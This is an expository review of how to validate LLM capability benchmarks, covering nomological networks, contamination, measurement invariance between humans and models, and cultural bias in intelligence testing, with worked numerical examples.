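Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity is the best one for language models. People who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well, including related abilities such as a good memory. A capability term therefore needs a network that spells out these expectations so researchers can test them.

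Freiesleben argues that Borsboom's account requires too much, because researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Kane's account requires less but doesn't explain what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Under this proposal, researchers would start from CHC theory or another network and write down how reasoning should relate to other abilities. They would then build and check tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Finally, they would check whether the scores correlate across models as predicted. Borsboom objected that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse partly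 because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running another fifty tests on a model is easy.

If a prediction fails, either the test or the assumed network of relations could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because AI benchmarks are often poorly designed, but also allows that reasoning may have different relations in machines than in humans. Researchers can therefore explain away almost any result unless they commit to their predictions in advance.

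Freiesleben also says that a model with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory conflicts with the human network. One such model is weak evidence of a conflict, since the network predicts only that the two abilities correlate across many models. For example, GPT-5 did better at reasoning than at working memory, but it scored higher than GPT-4 on both.

Convergent evidence is also easy to obtain in AI, because typical benchmarks correlate at around 0.7 whatever they are called. A new reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with existing ones even if it measures something else, so discriminant evidence is harder to obtain.

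### Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for discriminant evidence by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the best models barely beat the median model or because results depended on answer formatting. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another.

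For each pair of benchmarks, they also compared how well one shared latent variable predicted individual answers with how well a separate variable for each benchmark did. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate variables raised AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The method can detect a real difference, since the gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested refusing too much.

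In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as being designed to measure the same concept did.

Some benchmarks look mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might say the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

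Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore still be separate abilities beneath a strong general factor, as they are in people according to CHC theory. But anyone who uses these benchmarks to find the better reasoner will mostly be choosing the model that is better overall.

### How benchmark designers define and sample

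Critics were already objecting to overstated benchmark names in 2021, when Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that researchers were making very broad claims from limited tasks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues studied how common the problem was. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading AI conferences and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522, from which 29 experts selected and coded 445 that introduced a benchmark.

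| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned a contested concept, such as harmlessness. The questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks all came from readily available datasets, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with harder arithmetic.

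These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. It mostly records what authors did and reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its paper never discusses validity.

Tests of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, have had more basic faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged.

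### Matching the claim to the evidence

A benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from claims about a construct, which an evaluator can only infer. For example, accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test.

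Their main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They consider it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons at the level of a human expert, because that also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, which presents the argument to policymakers, calls such overgeneralisations common.

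Even the modest inference needs checking, since Olympiad problems don't require linear algebra. An evaluator can easily check it by giving the system the textbook questions. There is no comparable check for expert-level reasoning until someone decides what would count as having it.

Bean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GSM8K, which its creators recommended for studying informal reasoning. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but would want a clearer argument before anyone treats the scores as evidence about logical reasoning.

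### Contamination

Training data can contain the questions on a test, a problem known as contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share p of the others right, its expected score is

c + (1 − c)p

A model whose true accuracy is 50% scores 60% if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it has memorized the answers. Freiesleben points out that validity therefore depends partly on who takes the test. The same published intelligence test could measure reasoning in a child but memory of the answers in a language model.

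Contamination can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues note that a model can pick up partial answers or closely related material, and that researchers gradually settle on whatever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark. When other researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private, using a program to generate new ones, and adding a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find and remove the test from their training data.

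Leaked answers can also create false convergent evidence. A developer that collects more text from the web will probably pick up answers to several benchmarks, and its models will then do well on all of them.

### Achievement or intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, where "novel" means that the test-taker has ideally never met even that type of question. Removing leaked questions from a benchmark would therefore not make it a test of intelligence in their sense. They call success after study or practice "achievement", and they concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown much more achievement than intelligence. They suggested that "artificial general achievement" might better describe the general factor in benchmark scores.

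Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. After about 250 hours of training, two students reached 68 and 82, but in another study, training on digits did not improve memory for letters. People who retake Raven's matrices gain about two questions out of 36 each time, apparently because the format becomes familiar and not because they reason better. AI developers have trained systems on large numbers of Raven-style puzzles because the 60 in the standard test were too few for training.

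The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 partly weaken Gignac and Szodorai's argument. The best scores on its games, which come without explanation, rose from below 1% in the spring to over 80% by December. Success on unseen questions would not by itself refute the argument, because the trained students also repeated strings of digits they had never heard before. But the games differ from one another much more than strings of digits do, so it is now hard to defend a blanket claim that AI scores reflect only achievement.

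The timing still gives their argument some support, because the models did worst when the format was new, and developers then had months to prepare for it. The first results on ARC-AGI-4, before anyone can train for it, will be better evidence of intelligence in this sense than later ones. The distinction matters less to an employer who needs routine work done.

### Four uses of one score

Reynolds distinguishes four uses of a score. As a description, it shows how a system did on particular questions and needs only accurate scoring and calculation. As a measure, it stands for an ability and needs the kinds of evidence the validity theorists ask for. As a predictor, it has to forecast results on cases not used to build the forecast. As an input to a decision, it also needs a link to consequences and to the available alternatives.

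A test that succeeds in one role can still fail in another. For example, when language models were given questionnaires written for humans, their answers showed the correlations that theory predicts, but the scores ranked the models wrongly on actual behaviour.

Two well-supported inferences do not necessarily combine to support a third. Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Together, these findings do not establish that the finished memos are reliable, because the tool might still miss a crucial case in 20% of its searches. Neither study would detect those omissions, and a fifth of the memos would be defective.

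Legal research companies advertised that their products were free of hallucinations because they searched trusted databases. According to Reynolds, a later evaluation found that tools from two major companies hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The combination can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and the same requests. In Reynolds's second case, the systems with high benchmark scores mostly fail by leaving out authorities, which reviewers rarely notice, and the low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. These made-up figures show the effect:

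| System | Drafts with a defect | Defects that lawyers catch | Final memos with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark score | 40% | 95% | 2% |
| Higher benchmark score | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If each system writes 100 drafts, the lawyers catch 43 of the 50 defects, or 86%. If we applied that average to the higher-scoring system, we would expect defects in 1.4% of its final memos. The actual rate is 5%, which makes that system the worse choice.

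These cases also count against a shortcut that Caban proposes for testing agents, which is to multiply together the share of validity kept at each stage. A test pipeline that loses 30% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 20% when a program simulates the user and 25% at scoring would keep at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is a useful reminder that errors accumulate, but it shouldn't be used for calculation. In the first legal example, multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89%, although at most 80% of the memos are sound.

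### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A model's total score can't predict which questions the model will fail, because the total is the same for every question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which adds information about the questions. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, much like θ in item response theory.

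Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 models and 63 tasks, then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. These predictions were more accurate than those of methods that worked directly from the question's text, by the widest margin on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported an accuracy of about 88% for models including GPT-4o. That figure should be compared with how often the models answer correctly, because always predicting "correct" would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly.

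Good predictions on new tasks are evidence that the ratings capture something that holds beyond one benchmark. But these predictions don't establish that the scale labelled "metacognition" measures metacognition, because renaming all 18 scales would leave every prediction unchanged. The ratings can still help check what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues recommend rating GSM8K's problems this way to separate reading difficulty from reasoning difficulty.

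### When a good predictor is enough

A law firm that tests its whole research assistant on its own requests doesn't need to know whether the underlying model can reason. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. Similarly, evidence about economically valuable work would settle whether a system meets OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, and a benchmark score is useful only so far as it predicts that evidence.

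Some findings that sound like claims about constructs are closer to observations. For example, we can accept without a theory of memory that GPT-5 failed to recall a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues need a valid construct, however, to reject database searches as a substitute for memory, to describe 7 points out of 10 as a level of reasoning, or to compare that level with a person's.

Researchers need something like a construct to predict performance under conditions that no one has tested. A benchmark might predict performance at work for years because the same broad training improves both, then stop predicting it once developers train for the benchmark directly. Researchers couldn't foresee this from the old correlations alone, but they might if they knew why the two were connected. Borsboom's demand for a cause is most useful for predictions like these, even if researchers can't yet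 meet it.

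## Measurement invariance: the same test for people and machines

Comparing the test scores of people and language models requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both populations. A test could be a valid measure of reasoning in each population and still not support a comparison between them. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature, but a reading of 30 means a different temperature on each.

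### Loadings, intercepts and errors

Psychologists usually check for invariance with a simple model of a score:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score on a test or a single item, and η (eta) is the test-taker's level of the construct. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points the score rises for each unit of η. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when η is zero, and the error ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score.

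Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a strict definition by the psychometrician William Meredith. Among test-takers with the same η, the scores must have the same distribution in every group. Psychologists also use weaker levels of invariance, which permit fewer comparisons:

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests load on which construct | Describing both groups with the same constructs |
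| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average scores |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Comparing whole distributions of scores |

Suppose people's scores on a reasoning test follow x = 50 + 10η, where η is reasoning ability, and a person and a machine both have η = 1. The person's expected score is 60. The test has a time limit, and the machine reads instantly, which raises its intercept τ from 50 to 62. The machine's expected score is therefore 72, and the difference in τ accounts for the whole 12-point gap.

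If the machine instead had the same intercept as the person but a loading of 4, it would score 54 and the person would score 60. At η = −1 the order would reverse, with the machine scoring 46 and the person 40. A difference in error variance does not change expected scores, but it can affect how many test-takers reach a cut score, the score at which a classification changes. With an expected score of 60 and a cut score of 70, about 2% of test-takers pass if the errors have a standard deviation of 5, and 16% if it is 10.

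A single score can't show what caused a gap, since 12 points could equally come from a difference of 1.2 units in η. Several items are more informative. If two groups differ by one unit of η, items with loadings of 10, 8 and 6 should show gaps of 10, 8 and 6 points. No single difference in η could produce gaps of 30, −8 and 6, so at least two of the items must work differently in the two groups. This is called differential item functioning, and psychologists mostly look for it between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. The check can't detect something unrelated to the ability that raises the machine's score on every item in proportion to the item's loading, because the data would look exactly as if the machine had more of the ability.

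### Repeating digits backwards

In one standard test of working memory, people repeat a list of digits in reverse. As *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes it, participants see the digits one at a time and answer after the presentation ends, so they have to hold the list in mind while reordering it. A language model can usually read the digits from its input while it answers.

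De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open-weight models lists of up to 50 digits. The models could repeat more than 50 digits forwards, compared with an average of seven for people. Most could repeat between 11 and 20 backwards, compared with five for people. The authors call the comparison with human memory "inherently flawed".

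A backward span of 15 therefore doesn't mean that a model has three times a person's working memory. In the equation, the test's loading on working memory is high for people but could be close to zero for the model, which doesn't have to remember the digits because they remain in its input. Its score may depend instead on how well it can reverse a visible list. Deleting the digits before the model answers would not fix the test, because an ordinary language model would then have nothing to recall.

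Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared them with published human data. The models got 75% of nine-digit lists right forwards, against 33% for people, but only 61% of three-digit lists right backwards, against 96%. The correlations between tasks are more telling:

| Correlation of digit span with | People | Models |
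|---|---|---|
| N-back (does this letter match the one two or three steps earlier?) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Stroop (name a colour and ignore a conflicting word) | 0.06 | 0.44 |

N-back is supposed to measure working memory too, so a psychologist would expect roughly the human pattern. In the models, digit span has more in common with a task that tests control of attention. Perhaps both tasks depend on following an unusual instruction exactly. If so, digit span would fail even the configural level of invariance.

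This is the most direct evidence here about ability tests, but it isn't conclusive. Across a larger set of tasks, Hou and colleagues found no reliable difference between people and models in how strongly tasks grouped by type. No people took the text versions, so adapting the tasks to text could account for some of the differences. The study included no closed models and only nine models with 27 billion parameters or more. Among those nine, the extra errors caused by conflicting words in the Stroop task fell from 32 percentage points above the human figure to 4. The leading models of late 2026 may behave differently again.

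### Personality and attitude questionnaires

Much of the published evidence against invariance concerns personality rather than ability. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When the researchers told the models to imitate various people, the answers did not group into the five personality factors found in human answers.

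The 2026 position paper uses one questionnaire item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, to illustrate the problem. Among 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for 6% of the variance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the model's personality.

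The demonstration is weaker than it looks because the human loading describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between repeated runs of one model. A respondent with a perfectly stable personality would give the same answers every time, leaving no variance from which to estimate a loading. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

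*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 56 models with 20,993 people. The questionnaire includes both statements like "I worry about things" and statements like "I keep my cool". A respondent who answers according to a trait should agree with one kind and disagree with the other. Response bias is the tendency to lean towards the same end of the scale for both. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

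Attitude tests can also mislead about behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated largely as theory predicts; for example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.47). The researchers then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people of different races and give advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores did not predict how the models ranked by behaviour, and the sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with the corresponding behaviour.

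Jung and colleagues suggest that openly sexist statements may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. The behavioural measures are imperfect too. The sexism measure counts stereotyped words in letters, which captures only a narrow part of sexism. Still, a developer who relied on the questionnaires alone could have picked one of the worse-behaved models.

Replacing human traits with ones designed for AI doesn't solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five consistent factors, but on average they correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. The problem may therefore lie in asking models to describe themselves as well as in using human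 constructs.

These findings apply only partly to ability tests. Response bias can make a model that agrees with everything look extraverted, but it cannot produce a high ability score. A model that always chooses option B on a four-option exam gets about a quarter of the questions right. The personality results are a good reason to check ability tests for invariance, but they don't show that ability tests lack it.

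### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variants, and four people tried one question from each set. They were right 91% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, was right 98% of the time on a single try.

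People and models were least accurate on different kinds of questions. On the larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the final questions, models were most accurate on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. If the questions had the same relative difficulty for people and models, this correlation would be positive.

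The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates the reversal. They kept a question only if at least one of several models got it wrong at least once. In categories where models are strong, such as logical deduction, only unusually tricky questions would pass this filter, and those are also harder for people. Plain questions would pass in categories where models are weak. This selection could produce a negative correlation even if ordinary questions showed none.

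Another result is harder to explain this way. Among the final questions, models did no better on those that all four people solved (89%) than on those that only three solved (93%). These questions cover a narrow range of human difficulty, but within that range, human difficulty did not predict how accurately models answered.

The exam's main score is much stricter than single-try accuracy because a model must answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92% of the sets and Claude Fable 5.2 for 74%. Nobody asked people to do the same. If a person had a 91% chance of being right on each try, independent of the others, the chance of 16 correct answers would be about 21%. People's mistakes presumably cluster on particular questions, which would raise the figure. The same calculation gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70%, well below its actual 92%.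 Without human data, the strict score measures how far models fall short of perfect consistency, but not whether people are more consistent.

Similar totals can also come from different mistakes. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with the consensus of human participants on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, but it also got at least 32 right that people missed. Its total is therefore close to the human one, although its results differ from the human consensus on at least 60 questions.

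### Human groups on a capability scale

Item response theory could in principle put people and models on one scale even if they answer different questions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls this potential "largely untapped". One obstacle is that no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both the ARC puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles but do little better than guess on the science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

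An August 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives every test-taker separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored higher than every human group on science and about the same as skilled generalists on agent work. On fluid intelligence, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts.

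The extra axes allow people and models to have different strengths. But the method still gives each benchmark one difficulty and one set of loadings for both, so it assumes invariance rather than testing it. The data would hardly have allowed a test, since only 6% of the possible scores were available. The calculation gave a single set of axes only after the developers added assumptions, including that experts do at least as well as generalists on every axis. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average adults on fluid intelligence.

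The science result also depends heavily on what the benchmarks reward. On one test of chemistry knowledge, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The gap probably reflects how much chemistry the model can recall more than how well it could do research.

### The 80th human percentile

Suppose a developer announces that its system is at the 80th human percentile for reasoning. In the narrowest sense, this means that the system scored higher on a particular test than 80% of a particular sample of people, which can be established by counting, without assuming measurement invariance. Most readers will take it to mean that the system reasons better than 80% of people, and that interpretation does require invariance.

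The percentile can also depend heavily on the mix of questions. Imagine a test with a deduction part and a visual counting part, whose scores correlate at 0.5 in people. A system scores 2 standard deviations above the human mean on deduction and 0.5 below it on counting:

| Weight of deduction | Weight of counting | System's human percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 94th |
| 50% | 50% | 81st |
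| 25% | 75% | 56th |

A person with an uneven profile would have the same problem, but only about one person in 80 has a gap that wide between the two parts. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that uneven profiles are much more common in models.

A person's percentile on one test also helps predict their scores on other tests. Someone at the 80th percentile on one test is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. If a second test correlates with the first at 0.5, that person's expected score on it is 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 66th percentile. This calculation relies on correlations among people and doesn't apply to a machine, for which the correlations could be higher, lower or negative.

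Benchmark rankings may be more reliable than exact scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues discuss Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn from very different experience, so a ranking of one against the other on one task may not hold on another.

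### When invariance is unnecessary

Invariance isn't needed to claim that a system can do a task, or to compare it with people on a particular task, just as the law firm in Reynolds's example can test its research assistant without knowing whether the model reasons. If a hospital wants to know whether a system counts cells in microscope images more accurately than its technicians do, it can give both the same images and check the counts.

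A claim that an AI system has a human ability, or has more of it than most people, requires measurement invariance. Predicting performance on new tasks requires it only when the prediction is used to compare AI systems with people. An evaluator could show that scores on a reasoning test predict how well AI systems do legal research without showing that the test measures the same thing in people and AI systems. The prediction would then hold for AI systems of the kind studied, but it would not support a comparison with lawyers.

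Burnell and colleagues say their DeepMind framework concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. On that reading, their percentiles can describe performance accurately without invariance. But they also expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real-world settings, which goes beyond the tasks tested. They recommend separate tests for any particular use, and those tests would provide direct evidence of how well the system performs there. The AGI Score relies more on invariance, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people.

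As a remedy, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues propose tests designed specifically for AI. Such tests would suit comparisons between models, but they would not settle whether a system matches people, which is the criterion in most definitions of AGI. Answering that question still requires giving tasks to both people and machines, and Sühr and colleagues accept in their position paper that such comparisons can offer insight. Their argument is strongest against inferring from the result that a machine has a human ability.

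## Cultural bias and whose intelligence counts

Comparing machines with people also raises the question of which people. Psychologists and courts have argued for decades about whether intelligence tests are biased, often while using the word for different things. The complaint can be any of these:

- Groups differ in their average scores.
- Some items are unfairly hard for one group.
- The same score predicts different outcomes for different groups.
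- The test reflects one culture's idea of intelligence.
- The test has harmful origins or harmful uses.

A test can have one of these faults without the others. The complaints also change when an AI system takes the test, because it has no school place or job to lose. A misleading score can still hurt people, mostly those who use the system.

### Two judges and the same tests

In 1971 the parents of several Black children in San Francisco sued over classes for pupils California labelled "educable mentally retarded". Schools relied on IQ tests to place pupils in these classes, where 25% of pupils were Black, compared with about 10% statewide. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham ruled for the families and barred the state from using the tests this way. He found the tests culturally biased and held that nobody had validated them for placing Black children in classes he regarded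 as dead ends.

Nine months later a federal judge in Chicago, John Grady, considered much the same tests in *PASE v. Hannon* and reached the opposite conclusion. Grady went through the questions one by one and printed them in his opinion. He thought nine were biased or suspect, including one about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. He decided that nine were too few to cause a child to be misplaced, since psychologists also assessed children in other ways.

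The judges disagreed partly because Peckham focused mainly on what happened to the children and whether any evidence justified it, while Grady focused on whether the test questions were fair.

Unequal average scores are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because unequal schooling or health could produce a gap that the test measures accurately, and a bad test could produce the same gap. In 1996, Neisser and colleagues put the gap between Black and white Americans at about 15 IQ points. They found no adequate explanation for it and no support for a genetic one. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that Black Americans had gained 4 to 7 points on white Americans since 1972, although other psychologists disputed this.

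This complaint mostly doesn't apply to AI. Benchmarks are meant to show that some models score lower than others, and models have no history of social disadvantage that evaluators should take into account. If a model scores lower in Yoruba than in French, Yoruba speakers need to know about the gap and would be worse off if evaluators adjusted the scores to hide it.

### Item difficulty across languages

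Grady's method of judging items by eye is unreliable. In 1979 the psychologist Frank Miele found that, relative to the rest of the test, the question about the fight was easier for Black children than for white children. Test publishers therefore look for differential item functioning statistically, by comparing how test takers of equal ability from different groups perform on each item.

The same check works on translated benchmarks. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 multiple-choice exam questions in each of seven languages. All the models were small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language and compared the results.

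The average rank correlation of item difficulty between two languages was only about 0.5 on both benchmarks. It would be close to 1 if translation left difficulty unchanged. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Some languages are harder for models overall, which doesn't make any particular item biased. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested the remaining items:

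| | Mathematics problems | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items whose difficulty shifted from English | 48% | 32% |
| Least affected language | 34% | 21% |
| Swahili | 63% | 69% |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed a model's chance of correctly answering an item by about 22 percentage points when that chance would otherwise have been 50%. The percentages in the table exclude the stable items. If none of those shifted, the percentages for all items would be about 36% and 24%.

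Cultural content probably isn't the main cause, since arithmetic has little of it and the mathematics problems shifted more often than the exam questions. Poor translation and a shortage of training text in some languages are more likely explanations. Culture may still contribute, since the difficulty of the exam questions correlated at 0.59 across languages in science and medicine, but at 0.49 in the other subjects.

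Translation changed the rankings of models much less than it changed the difficulty of items. When Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose half the items, scores on those items ranked new models in much the same order as the full benchmark did in another language. The median correlation was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for the exam questions. Someone choosing between small models can therefore often rely on results from another language, but those results don't show how often the chosen model will be wrong in Swahili. Large models may behave differently, since the best ones get nearly all school mathematics problems right, at least in major languages, which leaves less room for item difficulty to change between languages.

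### Cleary's rule

In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased with respect to a group if it consistently predicts better or worse results than the group's members achieve. She compared the test scores and grades of Black and white students at three American colleges. At two of them, the same line relating scores to grades fit both groups. At the third, the line predicted higher grades for Black students than they got.

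Most later studies of colleges and employers also found either no difference or predictions that were too high for Black Americans. Neisser and colleagues concluded that, as predictors, the tests were not biased against Black Americans. The rule does identify predictions that are too low for women, who tend to get better college grades than their admissions tests predict.

A test can break Cleary's rule by overpredicting one group's performance even when it measures ability identically in both groups. Suppose two groups average 100 and 85 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and that true ability determines later performance in the same way for everyone. Because of measurement error, the best estimate of a person's true score is 80% of the way from the group's average to the observed score. Someone who scores 100 has an expected true score of 100 in the first group, but 85 + 0.8 × 15 = 97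 in the second. A prediction line fitted to the first group would therefore overestimate the second group's performance by the equivalent of 3 points of true score.

A test can also satisfy the rule if it disadvantages a group that teachers grade unfairly, because it will then predict the grades well. Peckham gave little weight to correlations between test scores and school grades because predicting that a child will struggle in ordinary classes doesn't show that a dead-end class would help.

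For AI, the groups in Cleary's rule are groups of users. Suppose a company finds that models scoring 90% on an English benchmark resolve 85% of customer complaints in English, then launches such a model in Swahili, where it resolves only 60%. If the company had relied on the benchmark to predict performance in Swahili, it would have overestimated it by 25 points. Overestimating a group's future grades in college admissions gets more of its members admitted, but overestimating how well a product works for a group leaves its members with a bad product.

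Cleary's rule is arguably more useful for AI than it was for college admissions. It doesn't require agreement about what intelligence is, but it does require evidence about performance in each language, which an English score can't supply.

### Tests outside their home culture

A test can predict well within one society and still make little sense in another. In *You Can't Take It With You* (1997), the psychologist Patricia Greenfield argued that ability tests depend on conventions that test-takers and testers must share. They have to agree on what makes an answer good, whether knowledge belongs to individuals or to a group, and why someone would ask a question they already know the answer to.

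Her argument drew on work such as Michael Cole's research with the Kpelle people of Liberia. Cole's colleague Joseph Glick asked Kpelle farmers to sort 20 familiar objects into groups. The researchers expected categories such as foods and tools, but the farmers grouped the objects by use, putting a knife with an orange, for example, because the knife cuts it. They explained that a wise person would do it that way. When a researcher asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into the expected categories. On a standard test, they would have been marked as unable to sort by category, although they could do it and considered it foolish.

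In the best-known recent reply, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019) reanalysed 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in 94 of them. This is good evidence that the positive manifold isn't limited to the West, but it doesn't show that average scores are comparable between countries. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) adds that the general factor can't determine which narrower abilities matter or which tasks belong in a battery.

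Some psychologists tried to remove culture from the questions instead. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces these efforts to the early twentieth century, when the US Army gave a non-verbal test to recruits who didn't speak English. Raven's matrices followed in 1938 and Raymond Cattell's "culture-fair" test in the 1940s. Their designers assumed that verbal ability came largely from education and so didn't belong in a measure of intelligence.

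The Flynn effect, a long rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, undermined the hope that abstract puzzles could be free of culture. James Flynn reported in 1987 that scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a generation in all 14 countries he studied. If abstract puzzles were free of culture, scores on them should have risen least, but they rose most. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982, so the median conscript of 1982 would have been at the 91st percentile in 1952.

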